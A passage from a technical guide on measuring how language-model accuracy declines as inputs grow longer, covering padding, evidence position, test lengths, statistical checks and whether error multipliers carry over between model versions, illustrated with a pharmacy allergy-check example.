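| HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% (12.5) | 25.6% (3.9) | 7.3% (17) | 39.0% (2.1) |

Accuracy fell in every cell, including those where the padding contained no words. Together with Chroma's results, this suggests that length has an effect of its own and that the kind of padding changes the size of that effect. On MMLU, the multiplier stays between 2.2 and 2.7 for every kind of padding, while on HumanEval it ranges from 2.1 to 17.

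Much of the loss came early. With essays as padding, Llama's MMLU accuracy was 41.8% at 7,500 tokens and 39.0% at 30,000. The odds of a wrong answer at 30,000 tokens were 2.7 times the odds with no padding, but only 1.1 times the odds at 7,500 tokens, so an analyst whose baseline is 8K tokens could not use the published drop without adjusting it.

The larger commercial models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on adding variables. Claude's figures are identical for two tasks in the table for these models, probably because of a copying error, so its results there are unreliable. The paper was peer reviewed for the Findings of the EMNLP 2025 conference, but its researchers ran each experiment only once.

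*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) disputes that masking text isolates the effect of length. Liu placed a statement such as a river's "secret code" among padding and asked small models for the code. With 32K tokens of visible neutral padding (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same padding, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 54%. The masking itself caused this drop, probably because it leaves long gaps between positions that did not occur in the model's training.

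Whitespace may be a poor neutral control as well. Liu gave the same model MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of padding. It scored 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with whitespace. Most of his models have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and he didn't test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. Length may still harm reasoning on its own, but the masked and whitespace results are weaker evidence of this than they appear. An analyst should not treat either curve as a pure length effect and then add the harm from distractors to it.

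### Choosing the padding for a risk model

Competing text reduced accuracy far more than neutral text in Liu's test. When he padded inputs of the same lengths, 8K to 32K tokens, with statements in the format of the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. The average number of these contradictory statements also rose with input length, from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768, so a curve measured with this padding would combine the effect of contradictions with the effect of length.

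Other recent tests found similar but smaller effects. *MUDDLE* (2026) compared documents on the same topic as the source with random documents of equal length. GPT-5 mini lost more accuracy with the same-topic documents and stayed near its baseline with the random ones. The researchers call the effect small and dependent on the model. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) found that replacing competing passages with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's score by 4.5 points when the passages were 50 words long but not when they were 80 words long. The measured effect can therefore depend on how a tester divides documents into passages.

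For the pharmacy, the analyst has to decide whether to keep the number of distractors fixed or let it grow with the record. A fixed number isolates length better. But a longer record probably has more old prescriptions and outdated allergy entries, and the risk model needs the error rate on those records. The analyst can measure both curves, one with unrelated notes as padding and one with real records, and use the second in the risk model. The gap between them shows how much the multiplier would change if the pharmacy cleaned up its records.

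When the real padding is unknown, an analyst can report a range of scores. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) used four kinds of padding, placed before or after the content, and plotted the highest and lowest scores across the eight combinations. Some models' scores changed little, while others' fell much more with English text than with the other kinds.

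### Varying where the evidence sits

Chroma found no notable difference among its 11 needle positions, although *Lost in the Middle* had reported that models often missed documents near the middle. Chroma's result applies to the simple task of finding one sentence. When Chroma had models copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, the models placed the odd word correctly more often when it came near the start.

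In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school mathematics problems either at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8K, 32K and 64K tokens. At 64K, when the padding consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right at the end and 8% in the middle. With Wikipedia and news text as padding, it scored 2 points higher in the middle than at the end. Across the first five models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the padding problems, compared with 22% at the end.

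Position therefore mattered mostly when the padding could supply a wrong answer, though Qwen 2.5-7B also lost about 30 points at 64K when the problem was in the middle of neutral text. Newer models improved unevenly. With worked solutions as padding, three of four recent releases scored within 6 points of their end-position accuracy at 64K. With unanswered problems as padding, all four lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle at the lengths tested. Chroma's test moved only the evidence, but Zhang and colleagues moved the whole problem, including its question, so a model may have been unsure which problem to solve.

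An analyst also has to decide what "the same position" means at different lengths. If the allergy is at the start of both an 8K record and a 128K record, its relative position is the same, but it is sixteen times as far from a question at the end of the longer record. Keeping that distance fixed changes the relative position. The fourth version of the perfect-retrieval study fixed the distance, and Llama lost less in that version than with whitespace between the evidence and the question. For a risk model, the analyst should sample positions as they occur in real records and report accuracy by position as well as on average.

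### Choosing the lengths

Test lengths should be ones the system will handle in use, with the shortest as the baseline. Doubling from 8K to 128K takes five tests. The analyst can then add lengths between neighbouring points that are far apart.

Tests at widely spaced lengths can hide changes in a curve, as Llama's results with masked text show. On adding variables, Llama scored 73% with 15,000 masked tokens, 61% with 18,750, 49% with 22,500, 27% with 26,250 and 47% with 30,000. The first and last scores alone would suggest a steady decline and miss the drop to 27%.

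The longest input also has to leave room for the reply, because overflowing the window can cause a sudden drop that is unrelated to how well the model reads. Zhang and colleagues capped DeepSeek-V3.2's padding at 60K tokens because the model could use up to 64K of its 128K window for reasoning and its answer. If longer inputs leave less space for reasoning, the curve partly measures the effect of that reduced space.

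### Tasks that get harder as they get longer

In some tests, longer inputs also make the task harder. Graphwalks, an OpenAI benchmark, gives a model a network of linked items and asks it to search outwards from one of them. A longer input contains a larger network, so the model has more searching to do. Chroma points out that this makes it hard to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests models on networks built from citations between recent scientific papers, with questions such as whether one paper can be reached from another by following citations. Its design allows the number of steps in the path, the size of the network and the amount of padding to vary independently. With the target length fixed at 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% on paths of 8 papers to 54% on paths of 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 83% and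 87% up to 16 papers and fell to 59% at 32. In a benchmark where longer inputs also had longer paths, these drops would look like an effect of input length.

When Tran and Saparov changed only the length, from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. They report that this drop is not statistically significant, but length could still have a meaningful effect. If each figure rests on 100 questions, the error odds at the longer length were 1.6 times those at the shorter one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 2.9, so they could have nearly tripled. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, but it answered none of the counting questions correctly in the main tests, so its accuracy on those could not fall.

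A curve from a task that gets harder with length can still be useful if the real work gets harder in the same way. Such a curve describes long records with hard questions, so the analyst should not apply it to long records with simple ones.

### Repeating runs and scoring replies

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same reply each time. According to *GYROval* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. The differences disappeared when the company used software whose results don't depend on which requests a server processes together.

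These differences may be small in a large test. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of 1,540 questions about long conversations, with scores that differed by at most 0.84 points. For agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a 3-point gain on a single run may be chance. Repeating the same questions also doesn't measure the uncertainty from which questions the analyst happened to pick. For *MemCode*, that uncertainty alone is about 2 points either way, more than the spread of the six runs.

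The problem is much larger with fewer questions. Zhang and colleagues used 50 problems per test, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy in one test rose from 76% to 90% when they changed the random seed. Baselines also varied within the perfect-retrieval study, where Mistral 7B scored 70.6%, 70.0%, 64.5% and 64.2% on GSM8K without padding in four experiments. That 6.4-point gap is almost as large as the 7.9 points the model lost when 30,000 tokens of whitespace were placed before the evidence. An analyst should therefore rerun the baseline as often as the long tests, with fresh questions and padding in some of the runs. Measuring rare errors requires even larger samples.

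Using a model to judge the replies introduces errors. Chroma's judge agreed with human labels on more than 99% of about 500 replies, but Chroma had revised the judge's instructions on those same replies until it reached that figure, so agreement on new ones may be lower. Even a 1% error matters when the tested model rarely fails. If a judge mislabels 1% of correct replies and 1% of wrong ones, true error rates of 4% and 10% would appear as 4.9% and 10.8%, and the multiplier would shrink from 2.5 to 2.2.

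Refusals should be counted separately. In Chroma's needle tests, models refused only 69 times in 194,480 calls. When they had to copy repeated words, Claude Opus 4 didn't attempt 2.89% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%, typically from around 2,500 words upwards. Chroma left these cases out of the scores. Because they are concentrated at longer inputs, leaving them out makes a curve of all failures too flat, while counting them as wrong answers makes a curve of harmful errors too steep.

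Tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. In Liu's tests, a four-digit number took three tokens with some tokenizers and five with others. An analyst who compares models should therefore build each document once, count its tokens with each model's own tokenizer, and record its length in characters.

Most of these faults leave signs in the data:

| Fault | How it shows | What to check |
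|---|---|---|
| Different tokenizers | Two models' curves have the same shape, but one is shifted sideways | Plot both against characters |
| Lengths too far apart | One step between neighbouring lengths accounts for most of the drop | Test lengths inside that step |
| Judge errors | Errors persist on very easy questions at the baseline | Hand-label a new sample of short and long cases |
| Refusals scored as errors | Errors jump at one length, and many of the replies are empty or near-identical | Plot refusals as a separate curve |
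| One run per point | The curve zigzags, or the baseline moves between experiments | Rerun the baseline and the longest length |
| Incomplete evidence | Accuracy is low even at the shortest length | Run the baseline with the full source documents |
| Rival answers in the padding | Wrong replies match statements in the padding | Search the padding for each wrong answer |
| Guessing | The curve is flat near the score for random answers | Count how often the model gives each answer |

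## Judging the shape: steady decline, flat stretches, sudden drops and reversals

With clean measurements at several lengths, an analyst can check whether a single slope describes the whole curve. It does if the error odds rise by about the same factor each time the input length doubles. It doesn't if accuracy drops suddenly between neighbouring lengths (a cliff), stays flat (a plateau) or recovers after falling (a reversal). Published curves contain all of these, and some result from how researchers built the test.

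### Eight lengths up to 1 million tokens

ATLAS, a test by Huang and colleagues, covers the widest range. They ran 26 models on 6,438 questions. The questions measure seven abilities (retrieval, combining scattered facts, multi-step reasoning, question answering, learning from examples, understanding code and remembering conversations) at lengths that double from 8K to 1M tokens. Most abilities have about 100 questions at each length. Code understanding has between 147 and 213, and starts at 32K because a software repository cannot be cut to 8K and still make sense. Two further sets of realistic document tasks keep their original lengths. Each model ran with its vendor's recommended settings.

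Huang and colleagues sort the results into three categories and combine the category scores with a harmonic mean, so a collapse in one category lowers the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average. A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 instead of 70.

On a plot that gives each doubling of length the same width, most models' scores fall in a roughly straight line from 8K to 128K. Beyond 128K the models differ. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview lose between 5 and 15 points from 128K to 1M. Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 66.4 to 54.4 between 128K and 256K. GLM-4.7, which ran without a reasoning mode, drops from 30.1 to 7.0 over the same step and then loses only 1.2 more points by 1M. That last flat stretch is a floor effect, since a score of 7 can't fall much further.

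The straight part of these curves is weaker evidence of steady decline than it looks, because a combined score can fall smoothly when its parts do not. If seven abilities each collapse suddenly but at different lengths, their average falls in small steps that resemble a slope. The mix of tasks also changes along the curve, because code tasks are added at 32K. GPT-5.2 scored 41 on code up to 128K, far below its retrieval and reasoning scores, so adding code could lower its combined score even if length did not hurt performance.

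The test sets at different lengths were also sometimes built in different ways. For question answering, the original benchmark supplied the sets at 32K, 128K and 1M, and Huang and colleagues made the other five by removing passages from the 1M set. For graph reasoning, they generated six of the eight sets. An analyst who finds a kink at 128K for either ability should check whether the way the sets were built changes there.

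The headline ATLAS scores also don't show the curve's shape, because they measure the area under it up to 128K or 1M. The stretch from 512K to 1M makes up half of the longer range. A model with a sudden drop at 256K and a model with a steady decline can have the same area, so a risk analyst needs the eight separate scores.

### Three lengths in generated documents

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* uses RIKER, a method in which a program fills templates from a database of invented facts. The database holds the right answer to every question, so no model has to judge the replies. Four of the twelve question types need one document and six need several. The other two test for fabrication by asking about people, things or details that the documents don't mention.

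The study ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. It tested all 35 models at 32K tokens, but at 128K and 200K it tested only the models that natively support those lengths, 26 and 11 respectively. Longer inputs contain more documents, so the questions that combine documents probably become harder as well as longer.

Four of the eleven models show how much the shapes can differ. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the factor by which the error odds rose at each step.

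| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K | Odds multiplier, 32K to 128K | Odds multiplier, 128K to 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.87% | 87.85% | 82.68% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.52% | 63.90% | 61.56% | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.42% | 83.20% | 57.11% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.26% | 85.81% | 37.65% | 2.3 | 10.0 |

The first step makes the input four times as long and the second only 1.6 times as long, so a steady decline should give a much smaller factor in the last column. Qwen3 Next comes closest to this, though its odds multiplied by about 1.5 per doubling up to 128K and by 1.9 per doubling afterwards. Llama 4 Maverick lost most of its accuracy early and then nearly levelled off. GLM 4.6's odds rose tenfold over less than one doubling.

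The study tested only three lengths, so it cannot show whether GLM 4.6 failed at one particular length or declined steeply from 128K onward. An analyst who needs its error rate at 160K knows only that the rate is probably between 14% and 62%.

### Curves that turn back up

In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, five open models judged whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. The researchers placed the evidence at eleven depths in filler from Wikipedia's article on llamas, at lengths of 2K, 4K, 8K and 16K tokens. Accuracy generally fell with length, but both Qwen3 models did worst around 4K and partly recovered at 8K.

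The dip is unlikely to be due to chance. On FEVEROUS, one of the three sets of claims, 4K was the worst length for Qwen3-32B at all eleven depths, by between 4 and 11 points. With that set's 4,000 claims, an 8-point gap is almost nine times its standard error. The researchers suggest that the models' attention or training may interact with particular lengths. The filler text could also be the cause, since every input at a given length contains the same article, and the part that fills 4K tokens might happen to lower these models' scores. A rerun with a different article would distinguish the two explanations. So far, the dip has been shown only in two related models with one filler text.

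Invented answers can also become rarer as inputs grow. In the RIKER study, Llama 3.1 8B made up answers to 40.0% of the questions about things missing from the input at 32K tokens and 32.2% at 128K. Granite 4.0 H Small went from 43.1% to 34.4%, and Llama 3.2 1B from 47.5% to 28.3%. All three were among the weakest models in the study. A model that handles a long input poorly may decline more questions or produce text that answers nothing, and either would reduce the number of invented answers. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell into endless repetition in 14% of its replies at 128K when the temperature was 0.

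GLM 4.7, a stronger model, also invented answers less often at 128K than at 32K, but the rate then jumped from 10.5% to 46.7% at 200K. An analyst who tested it only up to 128K would conclude that longer inputs make it safer.

A third kind of reversal appears when the added text is useful. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) gave models text to help them translate to and from Javanese and Sundanese, two Indonesian languages with little training data. The text was ordinary prose, instructions with answers, or sentence pairs with English or with Indonesian. They doubled its length repeatedly, from 128 tokens to about 1 million, and ran most settings five times on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. Translation quality rose, levelled off, and then dropped near the end of the context window, in some cases below the quality with no examples.

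The position of the peak is uncertain. Salim and colleagues write that quality typically peaks at around 16K to 64K tokens, but in their summary of the best results, the Qwen model peaks at 131K or 262K in 13 of 16 settings. The other model, Nemotron, usually peaks at 16K or below. The two accounts of Qwen differ because its curve is nearly flat in the middle, so tiny differences decide which point is highest. In one setting, its highest score, 0.300, was 0.002 above its score with no examples.

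A risk model needs separate length curves for added text that is padding and added text that helps with the task. In the pharmacy, extra pages of a patient's record are mostly padding for an allergy question, so errors should rise with length. If the chain also included hundreds of worked examples of correct allergy checks in the prompt, those might lower the error rate for a while.

### A claimed collapse at half the window

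Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, claim to have precisely located a sudden drop in performance. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a 128K window, on 1,000 reading questions and scored its answers with F1, a 0-to-1 measure of how far an answer's words overlap with the reference answer. The mean score was 0.565 when the input filled up to 40% of the window and 0.278 from 50% onwards. They place the threshold at 43.2% of the window, or about 55,000 tokens, and advise users to stay below 40%.

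The test used every text at its natural length. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives stronger evidence about length, because cutting or padding a text might itself hurt performance. But with natural lengths, the questions change along with the length, a problem that padding avoids. Half of the questions come from SQuAD's short passages and half from NarrativeQA, which asks about whole books and film scripts. A story of 50,000 tokens has different questions from one of 100,000. Scripts also tend to be shorter than novels, so the mix of the two probably shifts as the texts get longer.

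The switch from SQuAD to NarrativeQA does not explain the drop by itself, because all the texts above 20% of the window come from NarrativeQA and the drop comes between 40% and 50%. The switch does affect the stable stretch before the drop, which averages two different tasks. The reported SQuAD lengths are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues say that these texts fill 5% to 10% of the window, which would be at least 6,500 tokens, but they give the average passage as 700 characters, or roughly 175 tokens.

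Their method for finding the threshold strongly influenced the answer. Their five procedures gave thresholds between 41.8% and 45.0%, and they treat this agreement as confirmation. But four of the five look for a peak only between 30% and 60% of the window and then check that scores decline after it, so those four could not have placed the threshold at 20% or 70%, whatever the data looked like.

The theoretical support, which rests on rotary position embedding (the model's method of encoding each token's position), also has a gap. Wang and colleagues calculate that these encodings repeat about every 62,800 tokens, and their formula puts the threshold at 0.4 to 0.5 times that length, which would be 19% to 24% of the window. But they compare the measured 43.2% with the full repeat length, which is 49% of the window, and conclude that theory and experiment agree.

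Length may still cause a sudden drop in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, and a drop this large within one dataset is worth following up. An analyst can test this by keeping only the chapters that hold the answers to the NarrativeQA questions and padding them with unrelated text to 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the window. If accuracy still halves between 40% and 50%, length is the likely cause.

### Ruling out window overflow and other artefacts

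When an input overflows a model's context window, the resulting drop in performance can look like a sudden loss of ability. Huang and colleagues warn that the drops beyond 128K tokens reflect both real weakness and overflow, citing Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 as examples.

Suppose a model's window holds 200K tokens. For a 256K-token input, the ATLAS program has to cut 56K tokens, or 22%, from the middle. If a question depends on one fact at a random place, that fact is lost 22% of the time. If it depends on eight facts scattered independently, all eight survive only 14% of the time (0.78^8). Overflow can therefore cause a mild drop on one task and a severe drop on another, even if the model reads everything it receives perfectly.

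Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 18% between 128K and 256K. Its 200K window would cut off some of the text at 256K, and that loss alone could explain the drop. GLM-4.7's score fell by 77%. Lost text could explain a drop that large if the questions need many facts, but not if they need only one. The RIKER study also points to a real weakness in GLM-4.7, which had already lost 26 points at 200K, a length the study treated as within the model's window.

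An analyst can easily check whether an input overflowed the model's context window. The window size is in the vendor's documentation or an open model's configuration file, and the analyst subtracts space for the instructions and reply. Most servers also report how many tokens they received. If that count stops growing while the intended length keeps doubling, the software is cutting the text. A rerun just below the limit, at 190K tokens for a 200K window, then shows how the model performs when it receives the whole input. Accuracy by position also helps identify cuts from the middle, because they don't affect questions whose evidence is near the start or end.

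GLM 4.6 is a harder case, because its collapse came at a length it supports. If its window is only slightly larger than 200K, the instructions and the reply could still have pushed the total over the edge. Several details in the RIKER results count against this and other artefacts:

- The rate of invented answers rose from 13.8% at 128K to 71.6% at 200K. These questions ask about things the documents never mention. Removing text cannot make a missing fact appear, so lost evidence does not explain the rise. Lost instructions might, if they told the model to admit when it could not find an answer.
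- The server cut off at most 4.6% of the replies for running too long, and only 0.1% at the highest temperature. A shortage of room for the reply would have cut off far more.
- The choice of temperature changed accuracy at 200K by 7.5 points at most, whereas the drop from 128K was 48 points.

The serving software remains a possible cause of GLM 4.6's drop. DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers at the same rate, 14.38%, at three temperatures on AMD servers, while its rate on Nvidia servers ranged from 6.35% to 8.43%. The study suggests that the two types of server may have run different versions of the software. That fault appeared at only one length and was much smaller than GLM 4.6's drop, but it shows that software can add a bump to a curve. Running GLM 4.6 at 200K with a different software version would test whether the software was responsible. The collapse is probably real for the model as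 the study served it, but its exact position and cause are unknown.

### Testing whether a shape is more than chance

Even a perfectly steady decline looks bumpy when each point rests on a limited number of questions. Suppose the pharmacy chain asks its model 500 questions at each of five lengths and gets these invented results:

| Context length | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate, free fit | Error rate, monotone fit |
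|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 20 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 16K | 24 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 32K | 40 | 8.0% | 7.0% |
| 64K | 30 | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| 128K | 50 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The free fit uses the observed error rate at each length. The monotone fit assumes that errors never become rarer as inputs grow, so it pools neighbouring lengths where the data break that rule. Here, 32K and 64K share a rate of 70 wrong answers in 1,000. The analyst then checks whether the free fit is better by more than chance would explain. If the true rate were 7% at both lengths, a fall of 2 points or more from 32K to 64K would occur about 11% of the time, so the dip is weak evidence of a reversal and the monotone fit is adequate.

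This calculation treats the two sets of questions as unrelated. If the analyst asked the same 500 questions at both lengths, McNemar's test is better because it uses only the questions that the model got right at one length and wrong at the other. Most questions will have the same result at both lengths, and leaving them out usually makes a real difference easier to detect.

A change-point test checks a curve for a sudden drop. The analyst first fits a straight line to the logarithm of the error odds, counting each doubling of length as one step. The analyst then tries adding a jump to the line at each position in turn, first between 8K and 16K, then between 16K and 32K, and so on, and keeps the position that improves the fit the most. Some position will always improve it, because the analyst chooses it after seeing the data. To allow for this, the analyst simulates perhaps 1,000 sets of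 results from the straight line alone, with the same number of questions, and searches each set for its best jump in the same way. If fewer than 5% of the simulated sets show an improvement as large as the real one, a straight line describes the curve poorly.

The test works with the eight lengths in ATLAS but not with the three in the RIKER study, because a line with one jump passes exactly through any three points. A significant result doesn't prove that the drop is sudden, since a curve that bends smoothly downward would also fail the straight-line test.

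Analysts who examine many curves will find some cliffs by chance. The seven abilities in ATLAS give 47 steps between neighbouring lengths for each model, or 1,222 steps across 26 models. If true accuracy never changed with length, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 61 of these steps as significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 questions per length and accuracy near 80%, a step has to exceed about 11 points to pass the ordinary test and about 23 points to pass the corrected one, which will miss some real drops of moderate size. An analyst who cares about one model and one task should choose them before looking at the results, so that only a few tests need correcting for.

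The fact-checking study has a similar problem because it measures sensitivity to length by the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four lengths. That gap is almost always above zero, even for a model that length does not affect. On ClimateFEVER, which has only 907 claims, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 3 points. Some gaps there are far larger, including one of 25 points, so the effect is real, but small gaps on that dataset are little evidence that length matters.

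The best response to a suspicious drop is to collect more data around it. For GLM 4.6, an analyst could add tests at 145K, 165K and 185K tokens and repeat the ones at 128K and 200K. The new tests should use fresh questions, because the analyst picked out this drop for its size, and an unlucky set of questions may have exaggerated it. If errors climb steadily through the new lengths, a steep slope describes the model between 128K and 200K. If they stay low until 185K and then jump, the analyst should suspect a problem near the end of the context window and check the software first.

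### What the analyst can use

If the decline is steady and passes these tests, the analyst can use a single slope, such as the factor by which the error odds rise with each doubling of length. That slope applies to any length between the shortest and longest tested, including those nobody measured.

If the curve always falls but isn't straight, the measurements on either side of an untested length still limit the likely error rate. In the pharmacy's results, the error rate for 100K-token records should lie between the rates at 64K and 128K, or 7% to 10%. A cautious analyst would use 10%, because the pharmacy uses the model as a safeguard. This method assumes only that longer records are never easier, so it needs no formula. A confirmed reversal like the Qwen3 dip breaks that assumption, and the analyst then needs a separate multiplier for each tested length.

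One multiplier is enough for a flat stretch if the test had enough questions to detect a rise in error rate that would matter. With 100 questions per length, the curve could easily look flat even if accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. If a sudden drop is confirmed, the analyst should end the usable range at the last good length before it and treat longer inputs as a separate case with its own measured error rate.

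None of these shapes supports an estimate of accuracy beyond the longest tested length. Huang and colleagues found that a single test at 128K ranks the 26 models almost as the full set of lengths does, using 14.5% of the tokens, but they caution that it cannot detect cliffs at longer inputs. The slope before a cliff does not predict it either. At 32K and 128K tokens, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were within about two points of each other, and GLM 4.7 lost less accuracy between those lengths than any other model whose accuracy fell. At 200K, both GLM models had collapsed, while Qwen3 Next still answered 83% of the questions correctly.

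## Checking whether a curve carries over to the next model version

Vendors replace model versions every few months, and a multiplier fitted on one version may not hold for the next. Among version pairs with published scores, the old multiplier was almost exact for some and off by more than a factor of two for others, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### Running the comparison

The analyst keeps the questions, evidence, padding, lengths, prompt, settings and scoring program from the old version's test. When the new version comes out, the analyst runs the whole test on both versions in the same week, because the old version's servers may also have changed since the first test. The analyst then compares the scores at each length and, separately, the two multipliers.

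In the pharmacy example, suppose the old version gets 20 of 500 questions wrong at 8K tokens and 50 of 500 at 128K, an odds multiplier of 2.7. The new version gets 15 and 40 wrong, a multiplier of 2.8. Using the old multiplier and the new version's 15 errors at 8K, the analyst would have predicted 38 errors at 128K, close to the actual 40, so the multiplier carried over even though both scores changed.

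Whether two multipliers differ by more than chance depends on the number of right and wrong answers behind them. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of one multiplier is

√(1/wrong at 8K + 1/right at 8K + 1/wrong at 128K + 1/right at 128K)

The standard error of the log multiplier is 0.27 for the old version and 0.31 for the new one, which gives 0.41 for the difference (the square root of the sum of their squares). With these counts, one multiplier has to be about 2.2 times the other (e raised to 1.96 × 0.41) before the gap is significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real rise from 2.7 to 5.

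Most of this uncertainty comes from having few wrong answers at 8K, where tests take little compute. Increasing the number of questions at 8K from 500 to 2,000 lowers the detectable ratio to about 1.7. The formula usually overstates the uncertainty slightly when the analyst uses the same questions at both lengths.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, about two months after Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the new model was better at coding and vision and beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks. However, it did far worse than Opus 4.6 on one long-input test.

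The test is the eight-needle version of OpenAI's MRCR v2. A long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, such as for poems on the same topic, and the model has to reproduce the answer to one of them, say the fourth. The score measures how closely the reply matches the right text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports scores of 91.9% at 256K tokens and 78.3% at 1M. The blogger thezvi reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 256K and also did worse than Opus 4.6 at 1M, where other readers of the Opus 4.7 system card report 32.2%.

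The last column of the table shows the gap between each score and a perfect score as an error rate. This is rough because a reply can be a partial match.

| Model and setting | 256K | 1M | Odds multiplier, 256K to 1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fixed thinking budget of 64K tokens | 91.9% | 78.3% | 3.1 |
| Opus 4.6, adaptive thinking at maximum effort | 93.0% | 76.0% | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% | 3.1 |
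| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% | 0.5 |

The error odds at 256K rose almost eightfold from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but the odds multiplier from 256K to 1M barely changed. An analyst who retested Opus 4.7 at 256K and applied the Opus 4.6 multiplier of 3.1 would have predicted a score of 31.6% at 1M, within a point of the reported score. Applying a multiplier to error rates instead of odds would have predicted an impossible error rate of 109%.

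The close match may be partly luck. With the other Opus 4.6 setting, the prediction would have been 25.7%. Sonnet 4.5's score at 256K was so low that it could not fall much further, and it rose.

The match also doesn't help an analyst whose baseline is 8K tokens, because the published comparison starts at 256K. If both versions are nearly perfect at 8K, the multiplier from 8K to 256K rose about eightfold in one release, and testing the new version only on short inputs would not have shown the increase.

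The drop may come from a change in thinking, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. thezvi understands that Opus 4.6 reached its score with a very large thinking budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. Opus 4.7 offers only adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. The loss of the fixed budget can't explain the drop by itself, because Opus 4.6 did equally well with adaptive thinking at maximum effort. Opus 4.7 may think less in the same mode, and thezvi suspects flaws in how Anthropic implemented it. An analyst could check by logging the number of thinking tokens behind each answer and comparing the versions on questions where they used a similar number.

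Opus 4.7's new tokenizer explains very little. It lengthens an input by less than half a doubling at most. If the error odds rise by a factor of 3.1 over two doublings, then at that rate the tokenizer would raise them by a factor of about 1.3.

Opus 4.7 improved on another long-input test in the same release. On GraphWalks, a task that involves searching outwards through a network, thezvi reports a score of 58.6% with inputs from 256K to 1M tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 41.2% on what appears to be the same set. Anthropic's launch post also quotes a customer who found that Opus 4.7 had the "most consistent long-context performance" on the customer's own research-agent benchmark. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the customer and the quotation includes no scores by length. The GraphWalks gain is stronger evidence, and it means that a retest on one task can give the wrong direction of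 change for another.

Comparing published scores from different testers is a poor substitute for rerunning both versions. On MRCR at 256K, an outside evaluator measured 63.9% for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI reported 70.0%. Anthropic reworded an ambiguous instruction in GraphWalks and changed the scoring of questions whose correct answer is an empty list, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with those from the public version.

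### Versions that differ only on long inputs

By contrast, the three GPT-5 versions in ATLAS differ mainly in how much their scores fall at longer lengths. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Up to 128K tokens, they score 73.7, 73.4 and 74.6, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points, so the versions are practically indistinguishable. When the score covers lengths up to 1M, it falls by 21% for GPT-5.2, 14% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.5.

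These percentages understate the change, because a third of the combined score comes from document tasks that keep their original lengths. The average for retrieval, fact-combining and multi-step reasoning tasks has no fixed-length part. Huang and colleagues report it as an area under the curve. The stretch from 8K to 128K makes up about 12% of the range to 1M, so an analyst can subtract its contribution and rescale the rest to get the average score beyond 128K. For GPT-5.2, this is (58.7 − 0.118 × 88.0) / 0.882, or 54.8.

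| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 8K to 128K | 88.0 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| Average score, 128K to 1M | 54.8 | 62.6 | 77.2 |
| Rough odds multiplier between the two | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |

A company that tested each new version only on short inputs would have concluded that nothing had changed. If it kept GPT-5.2's multiplier for GPT-5.5, it would have greatly overestimated errors on long inputs. The pharmacy would then do some unnecessary double-checking, but in a cyber attack scenario, overestimating the model's errors would understate the risk.

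Other families in ATLAS moved in the same direction. The table gives each version's score up to 128K and the percentage it loses when lengths up to 1M are included. The GLM and Kimi models ran with reasoning on, and the DeepSeek models ran with it off.
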